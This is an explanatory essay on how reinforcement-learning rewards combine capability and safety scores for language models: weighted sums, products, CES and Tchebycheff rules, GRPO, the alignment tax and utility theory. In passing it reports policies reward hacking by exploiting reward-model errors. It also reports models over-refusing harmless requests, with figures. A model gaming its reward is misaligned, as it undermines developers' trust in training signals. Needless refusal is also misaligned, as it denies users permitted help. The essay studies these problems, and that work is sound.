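# Adding or multiplying capability and safety in training objectives: when one can be traded for the other

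## How training combines a capability score and a safety score

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The algorithm uses a single number per answer, the reward, but developers want answers that both do the task well and respect safety rules, such as not explaining how to build a weapon. Many therefore use a capability score to measure how well the answer did the task and a safety score to measure how far it respected the rules. A formula called the combination rule then merges the two scores into the reward. It can add them, multiply them, or count one only when the other passes a test. The choice of rule determines how much safety the system can lose in exchange for better task performance and still earn a higher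 reward.

### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In a training step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, drawing each at random according to these probabilities, so the answers differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run in which each step used 32 questions and the policy wrote 16 answers to each, or 512 answers per step.

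Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the policy writes four answers. On scales from 0 to 1, a clear warning scores 0.8 for capability and 0.9 for safety. A more thorough answer that also gives quantities scores 1.0 and 0.5. A vague answer scores 0.4 and 0.9, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. If training averages the two scores, the rewards are 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, respectively.

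The training algorithm then has to turn rewards into a change in the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does this by comparing the answers to one prompt with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group's mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The thorough answer with the quantities becomes more likely despite scoring 0.5 on safety, because averaging its capability and safety scores put it above the group's mean. A rule that gave zero reward to answers scoring below 0.6 on safety would have ranked it last.

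Adding the same amount to all four rewards, or doubling them all, would not change these advantages. Under GRPO, a combination rule therefore matters only through the order and relative spacing it gives to answers to the same prompt. Some researchers drop the division by the standard deviation, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does, which makes the size of the gaps between rewards matter too.

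Most recipes add a charge for moving the policy away from the model it started from. This KL penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the reason: training starts from a model that already has many abilities, and too much optimisation against an imperfect reward can carry it somewhere bad. With the penalty included, the general objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

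E[ f(C(x, y), S(x, y)) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy, C and S are the capability and safety scores, f is the combination rule, and E is the average over prompts and answers. π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice β is often tiny. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1 and replaced π₀ with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the penalty measured only recent drift, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some recent projects leave the term out. A developer should not count on it to protect safety if f itself pays for unsafe answers.

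### Where the two scores come from

Most of the experiments with language models use helpfulness as a proxy for capability and harmlessness as a proxy for safety. Both proxies are imperfect. Helpfulness is judged by which answers raters prefer, and those aren't always the correct ones. A refusal can get a perfect harmlessness score without helping the user at all.

The practice of measuring the two apart goes back largely to the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, they asked for help and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The team used the choices to train a reward model (a model that scores outputs),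 fitting it so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point means a predicted preference of about 73%. Only differences enter this formula: adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. Zero has no special meaning on such a scale, which is harmless when a developer adds scores and awkward when a developer multiplies them.

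Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Because the two datasets conflicted, developers had to decide how to merge them. Bai and colleagues merged them early, by training one reward model on a mixture. They also tried raising the weight on the harmlessness part of the training loss from 1 to 10. This lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion, so larger models seemed better at telling which standard applied to which conversation.

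Later work combined the two kinds of feedback differently. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) again collected them separately and started from assistants trained only for helpfulness. DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1, one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It then assigned each general prompt to one dataset or the other, so each answer received only one of the two scores and the balance between the goals depended on the mix of prompts. When the same answer gets both scores, an explicit formula f combines them, as when OpenAI later multiplied the two.

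The scores that go into any formula are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. In one test, the reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation of US elections with wrong figures than to an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues also split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one while checking it with the other. The two models' scores matched until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting its particular errors. DeepSeek ran into the same problem, which researchers call reward hacking, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. So a developer can choose the right f and still get a bad result if the policy finds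 unsafe answers that get a high safety score.

### Whether there is a trade to make

A Pareto frontier is the set of options in which neither of two measures can rise without the other falling. For any option inside the frontier, some alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Results from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) show the shape of such a frontier. *Safety Tax* took a 32-billion-parameter model already trained in step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuned it separately on two datasets, each containing 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. In SafeChain, the refusals follow long reasoning, while in DirectRefusal, a short fixed thought precedes a flat refusal. The paper measured accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

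| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |

No row beats another on both columns. Among these four models, anyone who wants fewer harmful answers has to accept lower accuracy.

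Whether every available way of gaining capability reduces safety is a separate question from whether the formula rewards such a trade. If one option is best on both scores, any rule that rises with both will favour it, so it hardly matters whether the developer adds or multiplies. The formula matters for options on the frontier, where neither score can be raised without lowering the other, because it determines which of them earns the highest reward.

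Training can also stop well short of the frontier. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. They thought this happened because refusing is much easier to learn than helping, so training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness could still improve. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The early policies' loss of helpfulness was unnecessary, so measuring the conflict between the two goals at that point would have overstated it.

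### The alignment tax

Researchers call the capability that a model loses through safety training the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Researchers still disagree about whether the tax is real and whether it can be negative, partly because they define it differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, which assumes that the tax is real. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the general score before safety training minus the score after, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference for reasoning but sets it to zero whenever reasoning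 improves.

The argument that safety training reduces capability rests on experiments like Huang's. Training on SafeChain lowered that model's accuracy by 7 points, and training on DirectRefusal lowered it by nearly 31. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable in the pipeline they studied. The survey also cites Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

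Bai and colleagues reported an "alignment bonus" from training language models to be helpful and harmless. Their small models did much worse on standard language benchmarks after this training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better without worked examples and about as well as before with them. A sceptic could fairly reply that the bonus is limited evidence about safety, since the comparison is with a raw model that had never learned to follow instructions.

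The gains may come entirely from the helpfulness half of the training. A cleaner test would compare two models with the same helpfulness training, only one of which also had harmlessness training. The coding results also support this explanation. The training improved the largest model's programming, but a good prompt improved the untrained version slightly more, so some of the gain was ability the model already had.

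Much of the disagreement depends on whether capability stays in the training signal. Huang's team trained on safety examples alone, after reasoning training had finished. DeepSeek mixed reasoning problems with helpfulness and safety prompts in R1's last stage, and the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. The combined training caused no visible loss on that test, though the reasoning rewards could have offset a loss from the safety part.

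Sun and colleagues studied the conflict between safety and reasoning within a single training update. Safety examples push the model's parameters in direction g_s, and reasoning examples push them in direction g_r. To a first approximation, the safety part of an update with step size η lowers reasoning performance by −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. This is a loss when the two directions oppose each other, because the inner product is then negative. In that case, the method removes the component of g_s that works against g_r. On a model with 14 billion parameters, average safety rose from 65.80 to 94.28 and average general capability from 73.35 to 73.84. On one with 7 billion, safety rose from 44.03 to 92.80 while capability fell from 65.50 to 64.82. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety signal did worse on the smaller model, scoring 78.65 for safety and 61.75 for capability.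 Two other papers also report small capability losses. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), which likewise restricts the direction of safety updates, found almost no decline on seven general benchmarks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found only a marginal effect from adding synthetic alignment data before the usual fine-tuning.

These results suggest that safety training doesn't have to lower exam scores, but they don't settle whether it has to make models less helpful. The 7-billion-parameter model from *SAVeR²* refused an average of 47.67% of harmless prompts across three tests of over-refusal (declining requests that the model could have answered safely), compared with 4.67% for the base model. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training data, the figure fell to 22.33%, but average safety on two benchmarks also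 fell, from 98.99 to 96.05. A mathematics benchmark measures neither change, which is a good reason to measure safety, user preference and task performance together, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends.

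## The exchange rate between capability and safety under each formula

The exchange rate is the gain in capability score that exactly makes up for a small loss in safety score, leaving the reward unchanged. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. If f(C, S) is the combination rule, a small loss of safety dS costs about (∂f/∂S) · dS in reward, and a small gain in capability dC adds about (∂f/∂C) · dC. Setting the two equal gives

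exchange rate = dC / dS = (∂f/∂S) / (∂f/∂C)

For a weighted sum, w_C·C + w_S·S, the derivatives are the weights, so the exchange rate is w_S / w_C. If the safety weight is twice the capability weight, a gain of 0.02 in capability offsets a loss of 0.01 in safety. The rate is the same whether an answer's safety score is 0.9 or 0.1.

For a product, C·S, the derivative with respect to safety is C and the derivative with respect to capability is S, so the exchange rate is C/S. An answer scoring 0.8 on both has an exchange rate of 1. If its safety score were 0.2, the rate would be 4. As the safety score falls, each further loss of safety therefore takes more capability to offset. For larger losses, the capability score must rise by the same factor that the safety score falls, so halving safety requires doubling capability.

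When both scores run from 0 to 1, multiplying them sets a minimum safety score that even a perfectly capable answer must exceed to beat a safer one. If the safer answer scores 0.5 on both, its product is 0.25, so a perfectly capable alternative needs a safety score above 0.25. Under an equal-weight sum, any safety score above zero is enough. In general, if the safer answer scores C on capability and S on safety, the minimum is CS for the product and C + S − 1 for the sum. The difference is (1 − C)(1 − S), so the product adds the most protection when the safer answer is mediocre on both scores, and almost none when it is nearly perfect on either.

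*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes weighted sums for two problems that result from the constant exchange rate. Good scores on some measures can mask a dangerously low score on another, and improving a score that is already satisfactory adds as much to the total as an equal improvement in one that is unacceptably low. The paper gives an example of two responses with the same total, one very helpful but dangerously harmful and the other acceptable on both measures.

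### One family of formulas

Sums and products both belong to a family that economists use to describe how easily one good can replace another:

f(C, S) = (a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·S^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the share given to capability, and ρ controls how well a gain in one score can replace a loss in the other. The exchange rate is

((1 − a) / a) · (C / S)^(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 1, the term with C/S drops out and the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches C^a · S^(1 − a), which with equal shares is the square root of the product. Taking the square root changes neither which answer scores highest nor the exchange rate, which stays at C/S. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum of the two scores. The family is called constant elasticity of substitution after the quantity 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two scores when the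 exchange rate changes by one percent. This elasticity is infinite for a sum, 1 for a product and 0 for the minimum.

With equal shares, the rules give these exchange rates for a capable but unsafe answer and for a safe but weak one:

| Rule | Exchange rate | C = 0.9, S = 0.3 | C = 0.3, S = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ρ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product (ρ → 0) | C/S | 3 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | (C/S)² | 9 | 0.11 |
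| Minimum (ρ → −∞) | infinite if C > S, zero if C < S | no gain is enough | 0 |

Every rule listed below the sum in this table gives safety a lot of weight relative to capability for the unsafe answer and little for the weak one. Under the minimum, the weak answer's safety could fall to 0.3 without reducing its reward.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks a partly dangerous question and the policy can give three answers. The full answer covers everything, the partial answer leaves out the dangerous details, and the refusal explains almost nothing.

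| Answer | C | S | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Partial | 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The full answer earns the most under the equal-weight sum, and the partial answer earns the most under the product and the minimum. But a developer who wants the partial answer can also get it from a sum by choosing a different weight. With the reward C + λS, the partial answer beats the full one when

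0.4 + 0.85λ > 1.0 + 0.3λ, so λ > 1.09

and it beats the refusal when

0.4 + 0.85λ > 0.05 + λ, so λ < 2.33

Any weight between about 1.09 and 2.33 works. For this prompt, the equal-weight sum failed because its weight was slightly too low, and the developer could have fixed it by raising the weight instead of multiplying capability by safety.

The product also gives a worrying result if the policy never finds the partial answer. The full answer earns 0.30 and the refusal 0.05, so training pushes the policy towards the unsafe full answer. A sum with λ above 1.36 would favour the refusal. Multiplication penalises low capability as heavily as low safety, and refusals have low capability almost by definition. That should reduce over-refusal, but a product can also be more permissive than a sum with a sensible weight.

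### Answers that no weight selects

If the partial answer instead has C = 0.5 and S = 0.62, it is still on the Pareto frontier, because the full answer is less safe and the refusal is less capable. Under the weighted sum, it now beats the full answer only if λ is above 1.56 and the refusal only if λ is below 1.18, and no weight satisfies both conditions. The product still ranks it first, with 0.31 against 0.30 for the full answer and 0.05 for the refusal.

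On a graph of the two scores, the new partial answer lies below the straight line between the full answer and the refusal. A weighted sum gives equal reward along straight lines, so whatever the weights, one of the two outer answers earns more than the partial one. Researchers call such an option an unsupported point. Selecting it requires a rule whose lines of equal reward bend, as a product's do. Researchers usually use the Tchebycheff rule, which measures how far each option falls short of the best achievable value on each score and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls here are 0.7 for the full answer, 0.5 for the partial one and 0.95 for the refusal, so the partial answer wins again.

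Training may not find a point even if the rule can reach it in theory. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with several scores, found that linear rules had difficulty in the dented parts of the frontier, as expected. The Tchebycheff rule found more varied solutions but lost some of them during learning. The frontier may also have no dents. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Tchebycheff rule to improve the software that surrounds an AI agent, and notes that the rule's advantage matters only when the objectives really conflict. On SecRepoBench, a benchmark for secure coding, two versions of the software traded one objective against the other in early rounds, but by the last round one version was best on both.

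#### If the policy may randomise

A policy could vary its response, giving the full answer about 54% of the time and refusing the other 46%. Its average safety score would be 0.62, the same as the partial answer's, but its average capability score would be 0.57, above the partial answer's 0.50. Judged on averages, the partial answer is no longer on the frontier.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. If policies may randomise, the average scores they can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and weighted sums with positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Weighted sums can miss some of these policies if each policy must always act the same way in the same situation.

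This gives a developer less control than it seems to. In the example, the mixture is optimal at only one weight, λ ≈ 1.357, where the full answer, the refusal and every mixture of the two earn the same reward. At 1.35 the best policy always gives the full answer, and at 1.36 it always refuses. Qiu and colleagues describe the same problem with two options scoring (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights every mixture earns the same reward, so a developer can't use the weight to select a particular one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that under a linear rule some deterministic policy is always optimal, even when random policies are allowed, so mixing never earns more than the best single option. A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual, but the reward itself is still highest at an extreme.

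For a product, it matters whether the developer multiplies before or after averaging. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the two orders lead to the same policies under a linear rule but to significantly different ones under a non-linear rule. In the example, multiplying the averages favours a policy that gives the full answer 69% of the time and refuses 31% of the time. Its averages of about 0.70 and 0.52 give a product of 0.365, well above the partial answer's 0.31. This fits a theorem in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026): when a score computed from averages always rises as any objective improves, the best policy mixes no more non-random Pareto-optimal policies than there are objectives.

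If the developer multiplies each answer's scores and then averages the products, the same mixture scores only 0.69 × 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.22, and the partial answer scores higher. Language-model training normally works this way, and it is also the better choice for safety, because refusing one user doesn't make a dangerous answer to another any less dangerous. But if a developer trains this way and then chooses between finished models by multiplying their average scores, that choice follows a different rule, which can favour a model that alternates between dangerous answers and refusals.

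The same issue arises when an agent acts over many steps. Suppose it scores 1 for capability and 0 for safety on one step, then 0 for capability and 1 for safety on the next. Multiplying the two scores at each step and adding the products gives 0, while multiplying total capability by total safety gives 1 × 1 = 1. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends combining scores at each step when the combination at that moment matters in itself, for instance when a dangerous combination should be penalised, and combining totals when the preference concerns the complete outcome.

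### Where the product goes wrong

The product did well with the three answers partly because both scores ran from 0 to 1 and zero meant something. Neither is guaranteed.

When the scores are multiplied and capability has no upper limit, a high enough capability score can make up for any loss of safety that leaves the safety score above zero. In the original example, raising the full answer's capability score from 1 to 3 raises its product to 0.9, far above the partial answer's 0.34. Any capability score above 1.13 would be enough to overtake the partial answer. Tripling the capability score of all three answers would not change their ranking, because their products would all triple. The problem arises with measures, such as distance driven or money earned, on which one option can score far higher than the rest. Taking the minimum of the two scores avoids this problem, because the full answer's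 reward would stay at 0.3.

The position of zero matters too. Adding 0.5 to every safety score makes the products 0.80 for the full answer, 0.54 for the partial one and 0.075 for the refusal, so the full answer overtakes the partial one although no difference in safety has changed. The reason is visible in the algebra:

C · (S + k) = C·S + k·C

When capability and safety are multiplied, adding a constant k to every safety score adds a bonus of k times the capability score, regardless of how safe the answer is. A shift of 0.07 is enough to put the full answer ahead, whereas a weighted sum would keep the same ranking after the shift. The zero of a preference-trained reward model is arbitrary, so multiplying its raw scores makes the exchange rate depend on where training happened to put that zero.

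Such scores can also be negative. An answer that is bad in both respects, with C = −0.8 and S = −0.9, gets a reward of 0.72, more than twice the partial answer's 0.34. When only C is negative, making the answer safer lowers its reward. A developer has to shift or transform the scores to keep them positive before multiplying, and the choice of zero point then sets the exchange rate.

When an answer's capability score is zero, the product is zero whether its safety score is 0 or 1. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group are useless, they all get a reward of zero and the algorithm has no difference to learn from, even if half of them are also dangerous. An equal-weight sum would still give the safe failures a higher reward. With the product, the training signal is most likely to be missing early in training or on the hardest prompts.

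A developer might try to make the product stricter by weighting safety more heavily, but constant weights have no effect on the ranking:

(w_C · C) · (w_S · S) = (w_C · w_S) · C·S

The weights only rescale every reward, so GRPO's advantages stay the same too. To change the exchange rate, the developer has to use exponents. The rule C · S^b has an exchange rate of b · C/S, so squaring the safety score doubles the rate. With b = 2, the full answer earns 0.09, the partial answer 0.29 and the refusal 0.05. The partial answer would stay ahead even if the full answer's capability score were 3, though only by 0.29 to 0.27. The refusal beats the full answer only if b is above about 2.5.

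### The Human Development Index

The United Nations changed a well-known index from a sum to a product in 2010, and economists then argued over the exchange rates it implied. The Human Development Index combines a country's life expectancy, education and income, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the two formulas side by side:

old index = (I_health + I_education + I_income) / 3

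new index = (I_health · I_education · I_income)^(1/3)

The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Index Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) explains that the geometric mean stops high achievement in one dimension from compensating linearly for low achievement in another. A one percent fall in any of the three scores also has the same effect on the index.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. It was about $9,000 a year in the richest countries but only $0.51 in Zimbabwe, which had the lowest income of any country in the index and so an income score close to zero. Under a product, when the income score is that low, a small increase in income raises the index enough to offset a large loss elsewhere. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year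 of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

Rodríguez, who was head of research at the office responsible, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just had a health crisis should put more emphasis on health than before, and that the old formula didn't allow for this. He also objected to reading the index as a measure of what societies value, since it was meant to describe people's capabilities.

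Both points are reasonable. A product gives more weight to changes in whichever score is lower, and that score may not be the one the designer was worried about. In the three-answer example, the refusal's lower score is capability, so a capability gain of less than 0.006 would make up for losing a tenth of its safety.

The index also shows how much depends on zero. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set zero for life expectancy at 20 years, on the grounds that no country in the twentieth century had a lower figure. For income, zero is at $100 per person, and the score uses logarithms. In the notes' worked example, Benin has a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. The formula then values a year of life at

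(ln 3,806 − ln 100) / (60.8 − 20) ≈ 8.9% of income, or about $340

If the scale's zero were at a life expectancy of 0 instead of 20, the same year would be worth about $230. Under the old arithmetic mean with the current limits, it would be worth about $390 wherever the zero was, as long as the scale's width stayed the same.

UNDP kept addition within the education score. It averages the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect, so that children's prospects can make up for adults' lack of schooling. A training reward could also mix rules, adding scores that can reasonably make up for each other and multiplying those that can't.

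### When a weighted sum rules out trades

A weighted sum always has a finite exchange rate, but the policy may have no capability to gain at that price. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible capability scores, and let δ be the smallest safety loss that the developer cares about. Lowering safety by δ or more costs at least λδ in reward, and the capability gained in return is worth at most R. No such trade can pay if

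λ > R / δ

If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and the smallest relevant safety loss δ is 0.1, any λ above 10 prevents a capability gain from offsetting a safety loss. If the safety score is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, δ is 1 and any λ above 1 is enough. The sum then ranks answers by safety first, and by capability only when they are equally safe. Whether a policy can offset a safety violation with capability when the scores are added therefore depends on the range of the capability score and the size of the weight.

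The guarantee has serious drawbacks when the safety score has many levels. At λ = 10, the refusal in the three-answer example scores 10.05 and the partial answer 8.9, although most developers would probably prefer the partial answer. Noise also becomes a problem, because an error of 0.1 in the safety score changes the reward by as much as the whole range of capability. No weight is large enough to provide the guarantee when capability has no upper limit or accumulates over a task of unknown length.

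The guarantee also covers only losses that are sure to happen. Suppose an agent can take an action that raises its capability score by 0.5 and has a 4% chance of lowering its safety score by 1. With λ = 10, the expected loss is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 gain, so the action raises the expected total score. A developer who also wants to rule out risky actions has to include the smallest relevant probability in δ, which makes the necessary weight much larger.

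### Two rules that agree on everything except gambles

The logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(C · S) = log C + log S

When both scores are positive, multiplying them ranks certain outcomes in the same order as adding their logarithms, because the logarithm of the product rises whenever the product does. The two rules also have the same exchange rate, C/S. Log-sigmoid rewards, which turn each raw score into a probability and take its logarithm, rely on this equivalence.

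The two rules can still favour different policies when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a bold answer scores 0.9 for capability, with a 90% chance of scoring 1.0 for safety and a 10% chance of scoring 0.01. A cautious answer always scores 0.7 for capability and 1.0 for safety. The expected product is higher for the bold answer (0.81 against 0.70), but the expected logarithm of the product is higher for the cautious one (−0.36 against −0.57). For a given capability score, the logarithm falls as much when safety drops from 0.1 to 0.01 as when it drops from 1.0 to 0.1, while the product falls only a tenth as much. If the worst safety score were 0, its logarithm would be minus infinity, and the logarithmic rule would reject the bold answer for any nonzero chance of that score.

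The logarithm also changes the spacing of rewards within a group, which matters under GRPO even without uncertainty. For the original three answers, the product gives advantages of +0.55 for the full answer, +0.86 for the partial one and −1.40 for the refusal. The logarithm gives +0.63, +0.78 and −1.41, which keeps the order but cuts the partial answer's lead over the full one by more than half.

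#### What utility theory requires

In the 1960s and 1970s, decision theorists worked out when each formula correctly represents someone's preferences. A formula does this, and is called a utility function, if its expected value is higher for whichever gamble the person prefers. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) is the standard book-length treatment, and *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) summarises the main results.

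The central condition is utility independence. Capability is utility independent of safety if a person's choices between gambles on capability stay the same whatever level safety is fixed at. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, distinguishes this from preferential independence, which is the same condition applied only to outcomes that are certain. Utility independence implies preferential independence, but the reverse doesn't always hold, so a developer can't settle the formula by ranking finished answers alone.

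If each of the two scores is utility independent of the other, the utility function must be additive or multiplicative. With u_C and u_S as the utilities of the separate scores, each running from 0 to 1, both cases fit one formula:

u = k_C · u_C + k_S · u_S + (1 − k_C − k_S) · u_C · u_S

Suppose an answer is worth 0 if it is worst on both capability and safety, and 1 if it is best on both. Then k_C is the value of an answer with the best capability and the worst safety, and k_S is the value of an answer with the best safety and the worst capability. If the two constants add up to 1, the last term disappears and the weighted sum is correct. If they add up to less than 1, raising one score adds more value when the other is high. The plain product is the limiting case in which both constants are zero, so an answer with the worst possible score on either measure is worth 0.

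A developer can test whether a sum is appropriate by comparing two gambles. One model gives perfect answers half the time and useless, unsafe answers the other half. A second model gives capable but unsafe answers half the time and safe but useless ones the other half. Both have the same average capability and the same average safety, so a developer who prefers one to the other shouldn't use a sum. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, an early paper in this field, defines independence through indifference between pairs of gambles like these and shows that it leads to an additive formula.

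People without mathematical training can answer such questions. Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance running short against letting blood expire. The nurse's answers satisfied utility independence, and the resulting function described the nurse's preferences reasonably well. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* makes the method practical for larger problems, because each condition to check involves only trade-offs between two measures or gambles on one.

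A developer could use the same method to find a formula between a sum and a product. Suppose they value a perfectly capable but completely unsafe answer at 0.1 and a perfectly safe but useless one at 0.4, and use each score directly as its utility. The formula is then 0.1·C + 0.4·S + 0.5·C·S. Of the three original answers, the full answer earns 0.37, the partial one 0.55 and the refusal 0.43. Unlike the plain product, this formula ranks the refusal above the full answer and rewards safety even when capability is zero.

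Both standard forms assume that more capability is never worse, whatever the level of safety. This may be false for dangerous requests, because a correct recipe for a nerve agent does more harm than a botched one. Preferences over capability then reverse when safety is low, which breaks utility independence. A product can express this reversal if unsafe answers get negative safety scores. With S = −0.5, a fully capable answer (C = 1) earns −0.5, while a mostly useless one (C = 0.2) earns −0.1. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves that, for the standard forms, if utility has no upper or lower limit, either some preferences reverse in this way or the formula must be additive. A developer who uses negative safety scores has to keep capability scores at zero or above, because two negative scores would multiply to give a positive reward to an answer that is both incompetent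 and harmful.

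## What happens to safety when it is one term in a weighted sum

Capability and safety often compete for a limited resource, such as the words in an answer, an agent's time on a task or the updates in a training run. When the objective is a weighted sum of the two scores, the policy maximizes it by using the resource wherever it adds most to the total. The resulting level of safety depends on the weights and on how much each score improves with more of the resource, which can change as models improve.

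### Splitting one unit of effort

Suppose a policy has one unit of effort and puts a share x into capability and the remaining 1 − x into safety. In the simplest case, each score is proportional to the effort behind it, so C = kx and S = 1 − x. The constant k is the capability score that a full unit of effort would produce. The equal-weight sum is then

C + S = 1 + (k − 1)x

The sum is highest when all the effort goes into capability if k is even slightly above 1, and when it all goes into safety if k is even slightly below 1. The product, kx(1 − x), is highest at an even split whatever the value of k.

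Returns usually diminish, because the first improvements are the easiest. Let C = k√x and S = √(1 − x). Under an equal-weight sum, the best split is the one where a little more effort on capability would add exactly as many points as it removes from safety:

k / (2√x) = 1 / (2√(1 − x)), so S = 1 / √(1 + k²)

The product is k√(x(1 − x)), which is again highest at x = 0.5.

| k | Effort on capability (sum) | C and S (sum) | C and S (product) |
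|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.85 and 0.32 | 2.12 and 0.71 |
| 10 | 99% | 9.95 and 0.10 | 7.07 and 0.71 |

At k = 10, the sum leads to 41% more capability than the product and 86% less safety.

A developer could accidentally raise k by recording distance in metres instead of kilometres, or k could rise because a better model gets more done with the same effort. Either way, a larger safety weight λ can compensate. Safety is then λ / √(k² + λ²), which stays at 0.71 if λ stays equal to k. If a developer sets λ to 3 when k is 3 and never changes it, safety falls to 0.29 when k reaches 10. If the capability score can't go above 1, as with the share of questions answered correctly, k can't either, and even the equal-weight sum keeps safety at 0.71 or more.

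The product behaves differently because it depends only on percentage changes. Raising k from 1 to 10 multiplies every gain in points by ten but leaves every percentage gain unchanged.

This result assumes that capability grows by the same factor at every split. Suppose instead that a better starting model adds one point to capability however the policy divides its effort, so C = √x + 1. The sum's best split doesn't change, but the product's moves to 25% on capability, raising safety to 0.87. If instead a task is worth little until it is nearly finished, so C = x², the product's best split puts 80% of the effort into capability. Safety is then 0.45, compared with 0.27 under the equal-weight sum. So a product can also lose a lot of safety if neglecting safety brings a large enough percentage gain in capability.

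### When safety has no weight at all

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a well-known theorem about attributes that are missing from an objective, so it does not show that a weighted sum with a safety term destroys safety. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising at once. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher.

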